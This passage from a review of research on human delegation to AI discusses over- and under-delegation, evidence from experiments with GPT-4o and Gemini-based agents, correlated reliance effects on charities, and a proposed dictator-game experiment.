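He and colleagues derived over-delegation from the predictions they measured, but nobody has yet observed it. Their participants never chose whether to let GPT-4o decide. The researchers also didn't measure how much effort it takes to study a problem or how much problems vary, so their data can't be used to estimate the losses.

There is good evidence that people delegate more when they expect more of an AI, which is one step in the argument. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher had 17% to 20% higher odds of letting it answer. Among people with similar beliefs about the AI, those more confident in their own ability delegated less. The researchers didn't assign beliefs about the AI at random, so part of the link may reflect a general trust in machines. More importantly, those beliefs were about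 accuracy, which is different from whether the AI would choose as the person would, since someone can be sure that a model has read the accounts correctly and still doubt that it would give the same amount they would.

The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang did concern preferences, and many participants picked the agent that matched fewer of their choices. But they had to pick one of the two agents and couldn't keep the decision themselves, so they couldn't delegate too much or too little.

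When people could keep control, they have sometimes delegated too little. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested offers, a coach commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate acted for the player. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

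Among the advisor, coach and delegate, 44% of participants preferred the advisor and 19% the delegate, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total earnings. The AI's offers created more value than people's own, but players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored them. The experimenters had assigned each player's values for the chips, so there were no private tastes to misjudge. The results therefore provide little evidence about self-projection, but they do show that a wish for control, which the theory leaves out, can keep people from delegating even when it would pay.

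Outside the laboratory, we don't even know how much people delegate to AI. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use the word only for cases where someone bases a consequential decision on an AI's answer with little checking or thought of their own. Most studies they review instead measured people's intentions, willingness or self-reported use. They also point out that when many people rely on the same system, their mistakes all go in the same direction, a problem that a theory of single users can't capture. A charity might barely notice one donor who gives too much. But if thousands of donors share an assistant that gives half by default, the charity could come to depend on their donations and lose that income when the assistant changes.

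An experiment could test whether mistaken predictions distort people's decisions to delegate. Participants would predict a model's choices in problems like the dictator game, then decide whether to let it choose for them with real money. Before deciding, half of them would see what the model chooses. If seeing those choices made people who prefer to give little delegate less, and people who split evenly delegate more, then mistaken predictions would have been leading the first group to delegate too much and the second too little.
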